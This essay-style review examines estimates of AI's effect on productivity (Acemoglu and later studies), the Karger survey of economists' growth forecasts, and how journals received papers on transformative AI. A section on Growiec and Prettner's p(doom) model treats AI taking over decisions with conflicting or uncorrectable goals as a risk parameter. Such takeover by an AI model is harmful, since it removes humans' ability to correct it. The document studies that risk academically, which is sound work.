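Misch and colleagues (2025), at the IMF, applied Acemoglu's calculation to Europe. They started from his exposure, profitability and savings figures, then added scenarios that used other evidence about which tasks AI can do. Their preferred scenario gives a productivity gain of about 1% over five years. Luxembourg gains 2%, because it has a lot of banking and other office work, and Romania gains less than a quarter as much. They also estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains by more than 30% if it halved exposure in the tasks, occupations and industries it covers.

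The IMF used a five-year period rather than Acemoglu's ten because the method does not capture longer-run transformation. The formula gives only a total gain, and the economist chooses how many years to spread it over. The IMF's total is about one and a half times Acemoglu's, but because it is spread over half as many years, its yearly figure of 0.2 percentage points is about three times his.

For the ECB, Bergeaud and colleagues kept Acemoglu's framework but remeasured exposure, using GPT-4 to assess 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations. They estimated that AI would raise euro area TFP by 3.5% over ten years. Adjusting for each country's readiness to use AI reduced the gain to 2.9%, ranging from 1.5% in Ireland to 3.3% in Belgium. With the saving per task in Acemoglu's working paper, a 3.5% gain would require AI to affect about 23% of GDP instead of 4.6%. The gain is substantial for an economy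 whose TFP had grown by only 0.5% a year over the previous decade.

At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) assumed a saving of 30%, close to Acemoglu's, but added an adoption rate and the links between industries. Through these links, cheaper accounting lowers costs for every firm that buys it, which increases the total gain, but industries that AI barely improves also take up a larger share of GDP, which reduces the gain. They estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year for the United States. A 2025 follow-up covering the G7 countries estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points of growth in output per worker where exposure is high, and up to 50% less in several others.

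*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps the 23% but doubles the exposure. It uses the same task ratings as Acemoglu. AI could not replace any of the work in 29% of jobs, but in more than a quarter it could do 90% to 99% of the work with little oversight. Alex Arnon, who wrote the study, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of it, which makes 40% of GDP exposed. He also assumes that labour savings will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and that firms will adopt AI gradually.

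Arnon projects that the gain will be 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and falls to about 0.04 points between 2055 and 2075, because by then most firms that can profit from AI are already using it. Productivity stays permanently higher, but its growth rate returns almost to what it would have been without AI.

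| Study | Main change from Acemoglu | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | — | 0.07 points |
| IMF, Europe | five years, other evidence on tasks | 0.2 points |
| ECB, euro area | new measure of exposure, country readiness | 0.29 to 0.35 points |
| OECD, US | adoption rate, links between industries | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, US | double the exposure, rising savings | 0.15 points |

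The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but based its inputs on their own reading of the research. They got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. Economists who agree on the method can therefore get very different results, and the narrow range of the official figures partly reflects shared inputs.

Aldasoro and colleagues (2024), at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), put the productivity gain of 1.5 points a year mentioned in the first section into a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and spending adjust until every market balances. They took that figure from Goldman Sachs and from a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, so their work is not evidence about the size of the gain. Ten years of 1.5% growth raises productivity by 16%, but GDP in the model ends up almost 30% higher because firms invest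 more and industries buy from one another.

The BIS model also includes expectations. Inflation depends on whether people anticipate the gains, since those who expect to be richer may start spending before the economy can produce more. The model therefore covers two links in the loop that Acemoglu's formula leaves out, from expected growth to spending and to investment. The loop is still incomplete, because the 1.5 points stay the same however much firms invest.

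### What US budget projections assume in 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that the US Congress uses to plan taxes and spending. In its outlook for 2026 to 2036, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people and firms use generative AI. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the previous outlook had not highlighted AI, and that CBO now expects it to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Over ten years this adds up to about 1%, a little more than Acemoglu's estimate.

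Slow labour force growth offsets some of that gain, and CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027. CBO estimates a two-in-three chance that GDP growth, before subtracting inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. That range of uncertainty is 24 times as wide as AI's contribution to growth.

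CBO expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because federal debt is larger and partly because productivity is rising faster. The Ramsey rule also implies that faster growth raises interest rates. CBO's published explanation does not include any effect of interest rates on how quickly AI improves.

The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget window, with interest rates below their 2025 level. That growth is 1.2 points faster than CBO's projection. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, it would raise the real rate by about 1.2 points if consumption per person grew faster by the same amount, so something else would have to lower rates by more than that. Lawder and Cowan report that the administration cites AI's productivity gains as a reason for lower rates, an argument that became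 part of the central-bank debate of 2026.

### The largest gain the formula can give

Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs are small, but the formula also has a ceiling. The last two rows of this table are illustrations with invented inputs, and nobody has forecast them:

| | Exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
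| Working paper | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.71% | 0.07% |
| Published version | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Much more capable AI | 60% | 80% | 50% | 0.57 | 14% | 1.3% |
| AI does every task at no cost | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.57 | 57% | 4.6% |

With the third row's inputs, the formula gives about the same productivity growth as Goldman Sachs forecasts. The last row assumes that nobody needs to work, yet the economy still grows more slowly than China's did in its boom decades. No input can be greater than 1, so their product can't be larger than the labour share.

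Strictly, Hulten's theorem doesn't apply to changes this large, and there are other ways to read the 57%. If costs fall by 57%, the same resources produce 2.3 times as much (1/0.43), which is growth of 8.8% a year for ten years. Alternatively, Acemoglu's multiplier of 1.75 for new capital turns a 57% gain in TFP into a doubling of GDP, or growth of about 7% a year. Korinek and Suh's 18% a year would multiply output more than fivefold over the same period. In all these versions of the formula, the extra growth stops once AI has taken over every task.

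Explosive growth needs the feedback described in the first section, in which higher output funds more investment in computing or AI speeds up research. Acemoglu's formula compares the economy before and after AI without modelling the years in between, so no choice of inputs can produce this feedback.

The model behind the formula does contain a loop of this kind, because its firms make machines out of output and then use the machines to produce more output. Acemoglu notes that output could become infinite without a condition on the cost and productivity of machines, so he imposes one. This restriction is reasonable for his purpose, which is to measure a modest change in an economy like today's. But the result is not evidence about whether explosive growth is possible, because the condition rules it out from the start.

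### The defence, and the evidence since 2024

Acemoglu writes that his paper does not address the possibility that AI will quickly revolutionise the whole economy, though he says nobody can completely rule it out. In an essay for Project Syndicate, he defends the ten-year horizon by arguing that nobody can confidently predict what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but that most of its effects in the next ten must come from existing technology and improvements to it. He could therefore base his calculation on measured quantities, and anyone who doubts one of them can replace it and see how the result changes.

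He also left out slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, both of which would lower the estimate. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms, which do much of the work exposed to AI, may be slow to adopt it. One study he cites found that digital technologies took at least 20 years to raise productivity substantially.

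The early data fit Acemoglu's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve of evidence mostly up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that firms were adopting AI quickly but that most used it lightly or not at all. Its effect on total productivity still looked small, and they traced the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. This only weakly supports a low ten-year total, because a technology with a large eventual effect would probably look much the same while most firms were barely using it.

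*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects in general but leaves out the most important ones. The limits he states partly address this objection. It applies more strongly to people who quote 0.7% as a forecast of AI's total effect on productivity over ten years, because they are treating the omitted effects as zero.

Of the four inputs, the 27% labour saving is the most out of date, because it comes from experiments with early tools and newer ones save more time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity (2024)*, a study of translators, replaced the 27% but kept Acemoglu's exposure and labour share. A larger follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity (2025)*, tested consultants, data analysts and managers and found gains about three times as large as the figure Acemoglu used. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by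 another 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task would take 57% less time.

Tripling the saving and changing nothing else raises the TFP gain to about 2% over the decade, or 0.2 percentage points a year. The gain may be closer to 1.2% if "three times as large" means that workers produce about 80% more an hour, which would cut the labour cost of each piece of work by about 45%. The new experiments therefore make Acemoglu's estimate look too low, but on their own they leave it within the range of the official studies.

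Data on how people use AI suggest even larger savings. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, compares Acemoglu's calculation with usage data from Anthropic. AI's reach is 18% to 20% of wages in both, so the 20% exposure figure has held up better than the saving. But people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI in the laboratory experiments, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. Adhikari estimates that AI adds 0.06 percentage points a year to growth based on the experiments, and 0.7 to 1.2 points based on usage. He attributes this sixteenfold gap to the difference in speed-up.

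In Acemoglu's formula, though, the speed-up can't account for the whole gap. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times his 27%. The rest most plausibly comes from removing the 23%, which multiplies the result by another 4.3. Usage data probably also overstate the average saving, because people tend to give AI the tasks it does well.

The 23% is therefore the input that most needs replacing. A language model can help with thousands of different tasks without a new system for each one, so firms may find it profitable much more often than computer vision. Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms use AI lightly suggests that profitable uses are still spreading slowly, but it doesn't establish what the share will be in 2034.

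Two of the paper's assumptions outside the four inputs are also out of date. Acemoglu assumed a modest investment response because generative AI did not seem to need much spending by its users, and he set aside spending by the companies that build the models. Carollo and colleagues found that investment in data centres had risen sharply, as had the prices of some of their components, such as memory chips. The formula leaves out this spending, which affects the economy years before AI makes most tasks cheaper.

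The other assumption is that AI will not change research much within ten years. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress (see the previous section) is evidence against this. The estimate covers only AI research, but better AI could raise the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving at once. Because the formula multiplies them, doubling all three would raise the ten-year gain eightfold, from 0.71% to nearly 6%.

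## A survey that separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy

Acemoglu's inputs mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the economy. The share of work exposed to AI depends on what AI can do, whereas the share that firms can profitably automate depends more on costs and business decisions. Forecasters could reach different totals because they disagree about either one.

Cunningham, who compiled the growth forecasts in the first section, argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people. The published forecasts partly support him, since Acemoglu considers AI that affects under 5% of tasks, and Korinek and Suh consider AI that does all of them. But AI's capability can't explain the whole gap between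 their forecasts. If AI did every task for free, Acemoglu's formula would give growth of at most about 9% a year for a decade, half of Korinek and Suh's 18%.

Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and thirteen co-authors tested Cunningham's explanation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and came to the opposite conclusion, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

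### Three scenarios for 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey took eight hours on average.

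Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated the probability of each scenario. They then forecast economic outcomes, both given everything they believed and assuming each scenario in turn. This lets the researchers compare respondents' views of the economy while holding assumptions about AI progress roughly constant.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
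|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | half of those that take a person eight hours | almost all of those that take up to five days | all of them, at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Research | writes literature reviews, rarely solves hard problems | makes rapid but incremental advances with human assistants | does years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | do so in any US home, as fast as most people | do so in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, faster than most people |
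| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The rapid scenario therefore rules out one common reason for doubting that AI will matter, namely that it might be too expensive.

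Economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year for both periods, given everything they believed. That is barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years, but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with.

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 1% and 7%. The United States last grew faster than 3.5% a year over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists expected larger changes in work and wealth, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62.6% to 55% and the richest tenth of households' share of the country's wealth rising from 71%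 to 80%. No group's median forecast was near the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues require for transformative AI.

### How the researchers split the disagreement

Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters. A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases. A's overall forecast is 4.4% (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2), and B's is about 2.8%. If B adopted A's probability and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%, which closes about two thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about AI.

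To apply the idea to a whole group, the researchers measure the spread of forecasts by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They divide it into four parts, two for disagreement between people and two for each person's own uncertainty. With two scenarios, the part due to disagreement about AI works out as

variance of people's probabilities × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

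In the example, the two probabilities are each 15 percentage points from their average, and average growth differs by 5.36 points between the scenarios. Disagreement about the probabilities therefore contributes 0.15² × 5.36², or 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.0. Disagreement about growth within each scenario contributes 3%.

The real economists show the reverse pattern:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
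|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |

For 2030, disagreement among economists about the economy is more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about AI. Both are much smaller than the uncertainty that individual economists reported about their own forecasts, which makes up more than four fifths of the total spread.

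The economists disagreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter put it above 60%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to make little difference to growth. The published shares imply that average growth in 2030 differs by only about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the other two combined, and the formula squares that difference. Growth in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy differs from growth in their business-as-usual scenario by 16 points. With a difference that large, the same spread of probabilities would produce about five times as much variance as the economists' current disagreement about growth within scenarios.

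Cunningham's explanation could therefore be right for forecasters who agree that very capable AI would transform the economy, but it doesn't fit the economists in this survey, most of whom expect such AI to have a limited effect.

The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, because respondents gave a full range of growth forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for their overall view. So when one economist expects slow AI progress and another expects moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts is counted as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. The error is probably small, because median growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 percentage points in 2030. Correcting it would reclassify perhaps 1 or 2% of the total variance.

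A more serious problem affects the figures for 2050. The scenarios stop in 2030, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about AI over the next 20 years. One economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in every scenario. Another thought that its abilities would level off at some point and that the state of AI in 2030 was a poor guide to 2050. Two people who assume the same rapid progress by 2030 can still disagree a great deal about AI in 2050, and the method counts that as disagreement about the economy, so the evidence against Cunningham is much better for 2030 than for 2050.

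### The reasons economists gave

Economists also explained their forecasts in writing. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms would adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they had electricity, cars and personal computers. One wrote that the typical manufacturer had taken 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Others mentioned the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

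Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to reorganise. Demography is a weaker reason in the rapid scenario, because a shrinking workforce matters less when machines can do most of its work at the same cost. The lack of precedent is relevant only if past technologies are a good guide to one that can replace people in most tasks, which is the point in dispute.

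The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 wrote more about scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them questioned whether US GDP would still be a useful measure, for instance if much economic activity took place in space. A few respondents also allowed for disaster. One superforecaster expected AI to boost growth massively if people survived, but entered growth of −100% as the low end of the range for 2050 to represent human extinction. The median forecast can be close to the historical average even when some respondents hold beliefs like these.

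Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of *GATE* who now runs the AI company Mechanize, gave his explanation for economists' caution at a Stanford seminar with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in October 2025. According to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he began with a survey of leading growth economists, who mostly expected the world economy to grow by about 2% a year over the next century. Most were 90% sure the rate would stay between 1% and 4%. Besiroglu argued that economists extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War and distrust models of abilities that nobody has yet observed. They also tend to study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper more than what entirely new abilities might do.

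He countered with a calculation that he considers as concrete as the economists' data. A data-centre chip costs around $50,000 and performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the chip could produce as much as a worker and pay for itself within a year, so productive capacity could double every year. The calculation assumes that chips stay at that price while everyone tries to buy them, and that the work keeps its value as machines do more of it. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long in a boom, though the first chips could still earn very high returns.

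Besiroglu's account combines the two explanations. Economists who ignore new abilities disagree with him about AI, while those who rely on the post-war trend disagree with him about the economy.

Respondents may also have accepted the rapid scenario without thinking through what it would mean. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". His account shows that someone can study AI's economic effects for years without seriously considering the extreme case, though it is not evidence about the 69 other economists. If some respondents had not considered that case, their survey answers would look like disagreement about economics.

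### Anchoring, and how extreme the rapid scenario is

The survey showed historical data beside the forecasting questions, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to that data. Some respondents also consulted official projections like those in the previous section. One superforecaster started from figures published by the CBO, the Federal Reserve and the OECD.

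This anchoring casts more doubt on the growth forecasts than on the explanation of the disagreement. If it pulled every answer towards the historical average by the same proportion, both kinds of disagreement would shrink, but the ratio between them would stay the same. But the ratio would change if respondents anchored more strongly in the rapid scenario, where they had the least experience to draw on.

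The rapid scenario is extreme by most standards, with AI that can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. But people still set the overall direction, and the scenario is less extreme than *AI 2027*, which describes superintelligence arriving three years earlier. The scenario also combines progress in thinking with progress in physical work. Respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so some of the apparent disagreement about the economy may be about robotics. The researchers believe this effect is limited because most of these respondents departed from the description in the same way.

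By late 2026, AI had met some of the markers for 2030. According to METR's measurements, the best system in August 2025 succeeded in at least half of its attempts at software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. That task length doubles every seven months in Whitfill and co-authors' data, a pace that would have brought it to about 11 hours by December 2026. Leading systems did often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly the slow scenario's software marker. AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which goes beyond the slow scenario's description of research. It had not yet met the rapid scenario's software marker, since even the AI Futures Project did not expect AI to replace all of a company's programmers until 2027 or later.

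The 39% probability that economists gave to slow progress therefore looks too high for software and mathematics. It may be more reasonable for AI as a whole, because the scenarios also cover robots.

### Who answered, and whether AI experts differed

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. Of the economists who took part, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited. The participants were also more often European and had published less in leading journals. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

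The researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents to correct for this. That lowered the headline figure, the median growth forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario, from 4.0% to 3.5%. Weighting can't correct for people who declined to take part because they found the subject uninteresting or the scenarios far-fetched.

AI experts and economists gave similar average probabilities of rapid AI progress by 2030, 16% and 14%. Their growth forecasts differed more. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert expected growth of 3.7% a year in 2025–2029, 0.4 percentage points more than the median economist, and 5.3% in 2045–2049, 1.8 points more. For the later period, the top quarter of AI experts forecast at least 10%, while the top quarter of economists forecast at least 4.5%. The groups therefore disagreed more about AI's long-run economic effects than about its progress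 by 2030, as Karger and colleagues' explanation implies, although the later forecasts also depend on what respondents expected AI to do after 2030.

A second sample also supports their explanation. In February 2026, a shorter version of the survey went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers questions about AI every month. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 and only half a percentage point more for 2045–2049. However, the two groups of economists may differ in ways other than their views on AI progress.

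The AI experts in the main survey don't represent the most optimistic people in the industry, such as Amodei. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the part of the range where explosive growth begins. The survey is therefore good evidence about disagreement among economists, but weak evidence about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

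### No questions about interest rates, saving or investment

The survey covered GDP, productivity, employment, labour's share of output, wealth, household income, life satisfaction and the share of US electricity that AI will use, but not interest rates, saving or investment. Respondents had to predict inflation for March 2026, but without an interest rate forecast, their answers don't show what real interest rate they expected.

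The omission is unlikely to come from ignorance, because Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the study by Chow and colleagues that links transformative AI to real interest rates. A single omission would usually be weak evidence of a gap between the fields, but this survey ran to eight hours and covered even life satisfaction, so the researchers evidently didn't consider interest rates and investment essential to a picture of AI's economic effects. Cunningham's table of forecasts also has no columns for interest rates or saving, though it has columns for employment, labour's share of income and computing power.

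One question came close to covering the missing link between investment and AI progress. The researchers described a government "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI, about $120 billion, and asked how it would change the probability of each scenario. Economists expected it to add about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth by 2030. But a sales tax would pay for the programme, so respondents didn't have to consider how borrowing might affect interest rates. The project's yearly spending would also be only about a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested in 2025, and no question covered private investment.

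The productivity forecasts give an indirect idea of how much investment economists had in mind. Output per hour grows either because TFP rises or because workers have more capital (better-trained workers also help a little). Subtracting TFP growth from the growth of output per hour therefore gives a rough estimate of capital's contribution:

| Economists' median forecasts | Output per hour | TFP | Difference, mostly capital |
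|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| All things considered, 2030 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 points |
| Rapid progress, 2030 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.2 points |
| Rapid progress, 2050 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 points |

The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no economist holds this combination of views. Still, they suggest that capital would contribute slightly less to growth in the next few years than it does now, and only half a point more in 2050 even after rapid progress. This is surprising because many respondents wrote that enormous spending on data centres would make capital responsible for a larger share of productivity gains. A direct question about investment would have exposed the mismatch and let respondents correct one of their answers.

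Some respondents brought up finance unprompted. AI policy specialists mentioned the danger of an investment bubble more often than any other group, and one wrote that if AI fell short of expectations, companies would find it much harder to raise more money. An economist mentioned concerns about the debts of the largest data-centre owners. These comments describe part of the loop in the first section, in which expectations about AI determine how much money is available to improve it. The scenarios excluded this effect because they fixed AI's abilities in 2030 before respondents considered the economy.

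## Journals, careers and funding in the two fields

An economist can answer a survey about transformative AI in a day, but a paper on the subject takes months to write and then has to get into a journal. Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has given an unusually frank account of how badly trying to publish such work can go. If his experience is typical, economists may neglect the subject because working on it harms their careers, whatever they believe about AI.

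### A paper on growth and extinction

Among AI researchers, *p(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much of this risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. They divided the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human ones from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

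p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four are 50%, p(doom) comes to 19%.

They then compared two futures. If AI doesn't take over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. If it does, consumption might grow by 30% a year, or everyone might die. In their main case, people discount the future by 3% a year and the Ramsey rule's σ, which in their model also measures how much people dislike risk, is 1.5. With these values, society should build transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

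The limit is this low because a σ above 1 caps the welfare people can get from consumption. With σ at 1.5, ordinary growth provides 99.7% of the welfare that a perfectly safe AI boom would, so society would risk extinction for little gain. The result depends heavily on σ. The acceptable risk rises to 45% with σ at 1 and falls to about 0.001% with σ at 2. But even with σ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

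Like most macroeconomists who write about AI, they fix the growth rate in advance. They note that it would depend on how much the economy saves, but they don't calculate it. Under the Ramsey rule, their 30% growth rate implies a real interest rate of 48% (3 + 1.5 × 30), which they don't discuss.

### Seven rejections, then publication

According to Growiec, conference audiences liked the paper, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. The editors of one of these, *Futures*, which covers how people anticipate the future, said the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal rejected the paper after sending it to two referees. One called the probabilities highly subjective, and the other found too little factual support. The first referee also wanted practical methods for keeping AI's goals in line with human ones, and thought it too absolute to assume that nobody could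 ever reverse an AI takeover.

Growiec replied that the probabilities have to be subjective, since nobody can study past cases in which AI wiped out humanity. He added that the argument doesn't depend on them, because even a very small risk justifies more spending on safety. That is true of the spending, but the referees had a point about the decision to build the AI at all, which depends more on the probabilities. If σ is 1 and the acceptable risk is 45%, society should stop if the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is right that p(doom) is about 50%, and go ahead if Elon Musk is right that it is 10 to 20%. The estimates are also unstable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average probability of human extinction by 2100 fell from 9% in February 2025 to 5% in March 2026.

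The paper has since come out, and Growiec lists it in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026). He and Prettner posted the replication files on 29 May 2026, less than 15 months after the first draft. That isn't slow for economics, where papers often circulate for years. They also became more careful about probabilities between versions. In the 2025 introduction, they promised to assess how likely each outcome was. In the April 2026 version, where they thank an editor and two reviewers, they decline to predict p(doom), label their figures as illustrations and ask only how much risk would be acceptable. Their follow-up, *The Paradox of Doom*, is still a preprint.

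Seven rejections in a row are weaker evidence of hostility than they seem, because economics journals reject many papers without review. If every journal rejected half of its submissions without review, an average paper would have a 1 in 128 chance of seven such rejections in a row. At 70%, the chance would be 1 in 12. Authors who have been rejected this many times in a row are also the most likely to write about it. A proper test would compare papers on transformative AI with similar papers on other subjects, which Growiec does not do.

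He blames journals' preference for studies based on data, since AI changes so fast that the data are obsolete by the time anyone has analysed them. He also suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away. The first complaint is partly right, since Acemoglu's estimate relies on an experiment with ChatGPT-3.5. But neither problem can affect every journal, because a leading one had already published a paper on almost the same question.

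### Prominence and invitation

That paper was *The AI Dilemma* (2024), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could bring both faster growth and extinction. He had no data on extinction either. Growiec and Prettner present their main advance on Jones as letting the danger arrive late, whereas he treats it as a single gamble. That suggests a more ordinary reason for some of the rejections, since editors expect the second paper on a question to add a good deal to the first.

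Jones was also much better known. The biography published with his *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) lists him as a fellow of the Econometric Society and a former co-editor of *Econometrica*, one of the profession's top journals. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly American academic economists, had put *The AI Dilemma* on the programme of its *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference, Fall 2023* (2023) before the journal published it. Growiec credits Jones's reputation with getting the warning into print.

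Less prominent authors did get published, but in less prominent journals. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) had already appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal based in Lithuania. Another researcher told Growiec that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections. An author's prominence therefore seems to affect which journal accepts a paper, and how soon, more than whether any journal does.

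Most leading economists came to the subject by invitation. The NBER, whose conferences are by invitation (NBER, *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop*, 2025), held a two-day workshop at Stanford in September 2025 (NBER, *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, 2025). The University of Chicago Press published the papers in 2026 as a book of sixteen studies, edited by Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson. NBER advertises the book as the work of "top economists".

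In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the editors Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount that Brynjolfsson asked contributors to suspend disbelief, assume that the technology exists and work out what would follow in their own specialities. Contributors therefore didn't have to defend the probability that such AI would arrive, which was the obstacle Growiec and Prettner had run into.

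Outsiders had an easier time with subjects that involve data. NBER invited submissions from anyone for its May 2026 conference, *AI and Economic Measurement*, and particularly encouraged new data, though it also welcomed theory. That fits Growiec's complaint, but one open call is weak evidence.

Jones's next article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), also appeared in a journal that commissions most of what it prints. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published it in its summer issue, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones argues that the tasks AI can't yet do will delay large economic gains, while the dangers may come sooner. The NBER editors, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, published their own agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), in a computing journal, *Communications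 of the ACM*.

The NBER book gave economists a respectable place to write about transformative AI, but it did little to supply the missing links between AI progress and finance. Agrawal and his co-editors' summaries of the sixteen chapters cover subjects from innovation and monopoly to taxes and the meaning of work, but none mentions interest rates.

### Why economists might stay away

The intellectual explanations come mostly from economists who do work on transformative AI and from critics outside the profession, so they describe other people's reasons for not working on it.

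One economist attributes the resistance to pride. For two centuries, economists have told a worried public that machines make people richer without leaving them permanently out of work, and they have been right. That record deserves weight, but it comes from machines that took over some tasks and left people others to move into, whereas AI that could do every task would leave them none. Economists have known of this possibility since at least 2017, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the NBER's first conference on AI that computers would eventually be able to do nearly everything people can.

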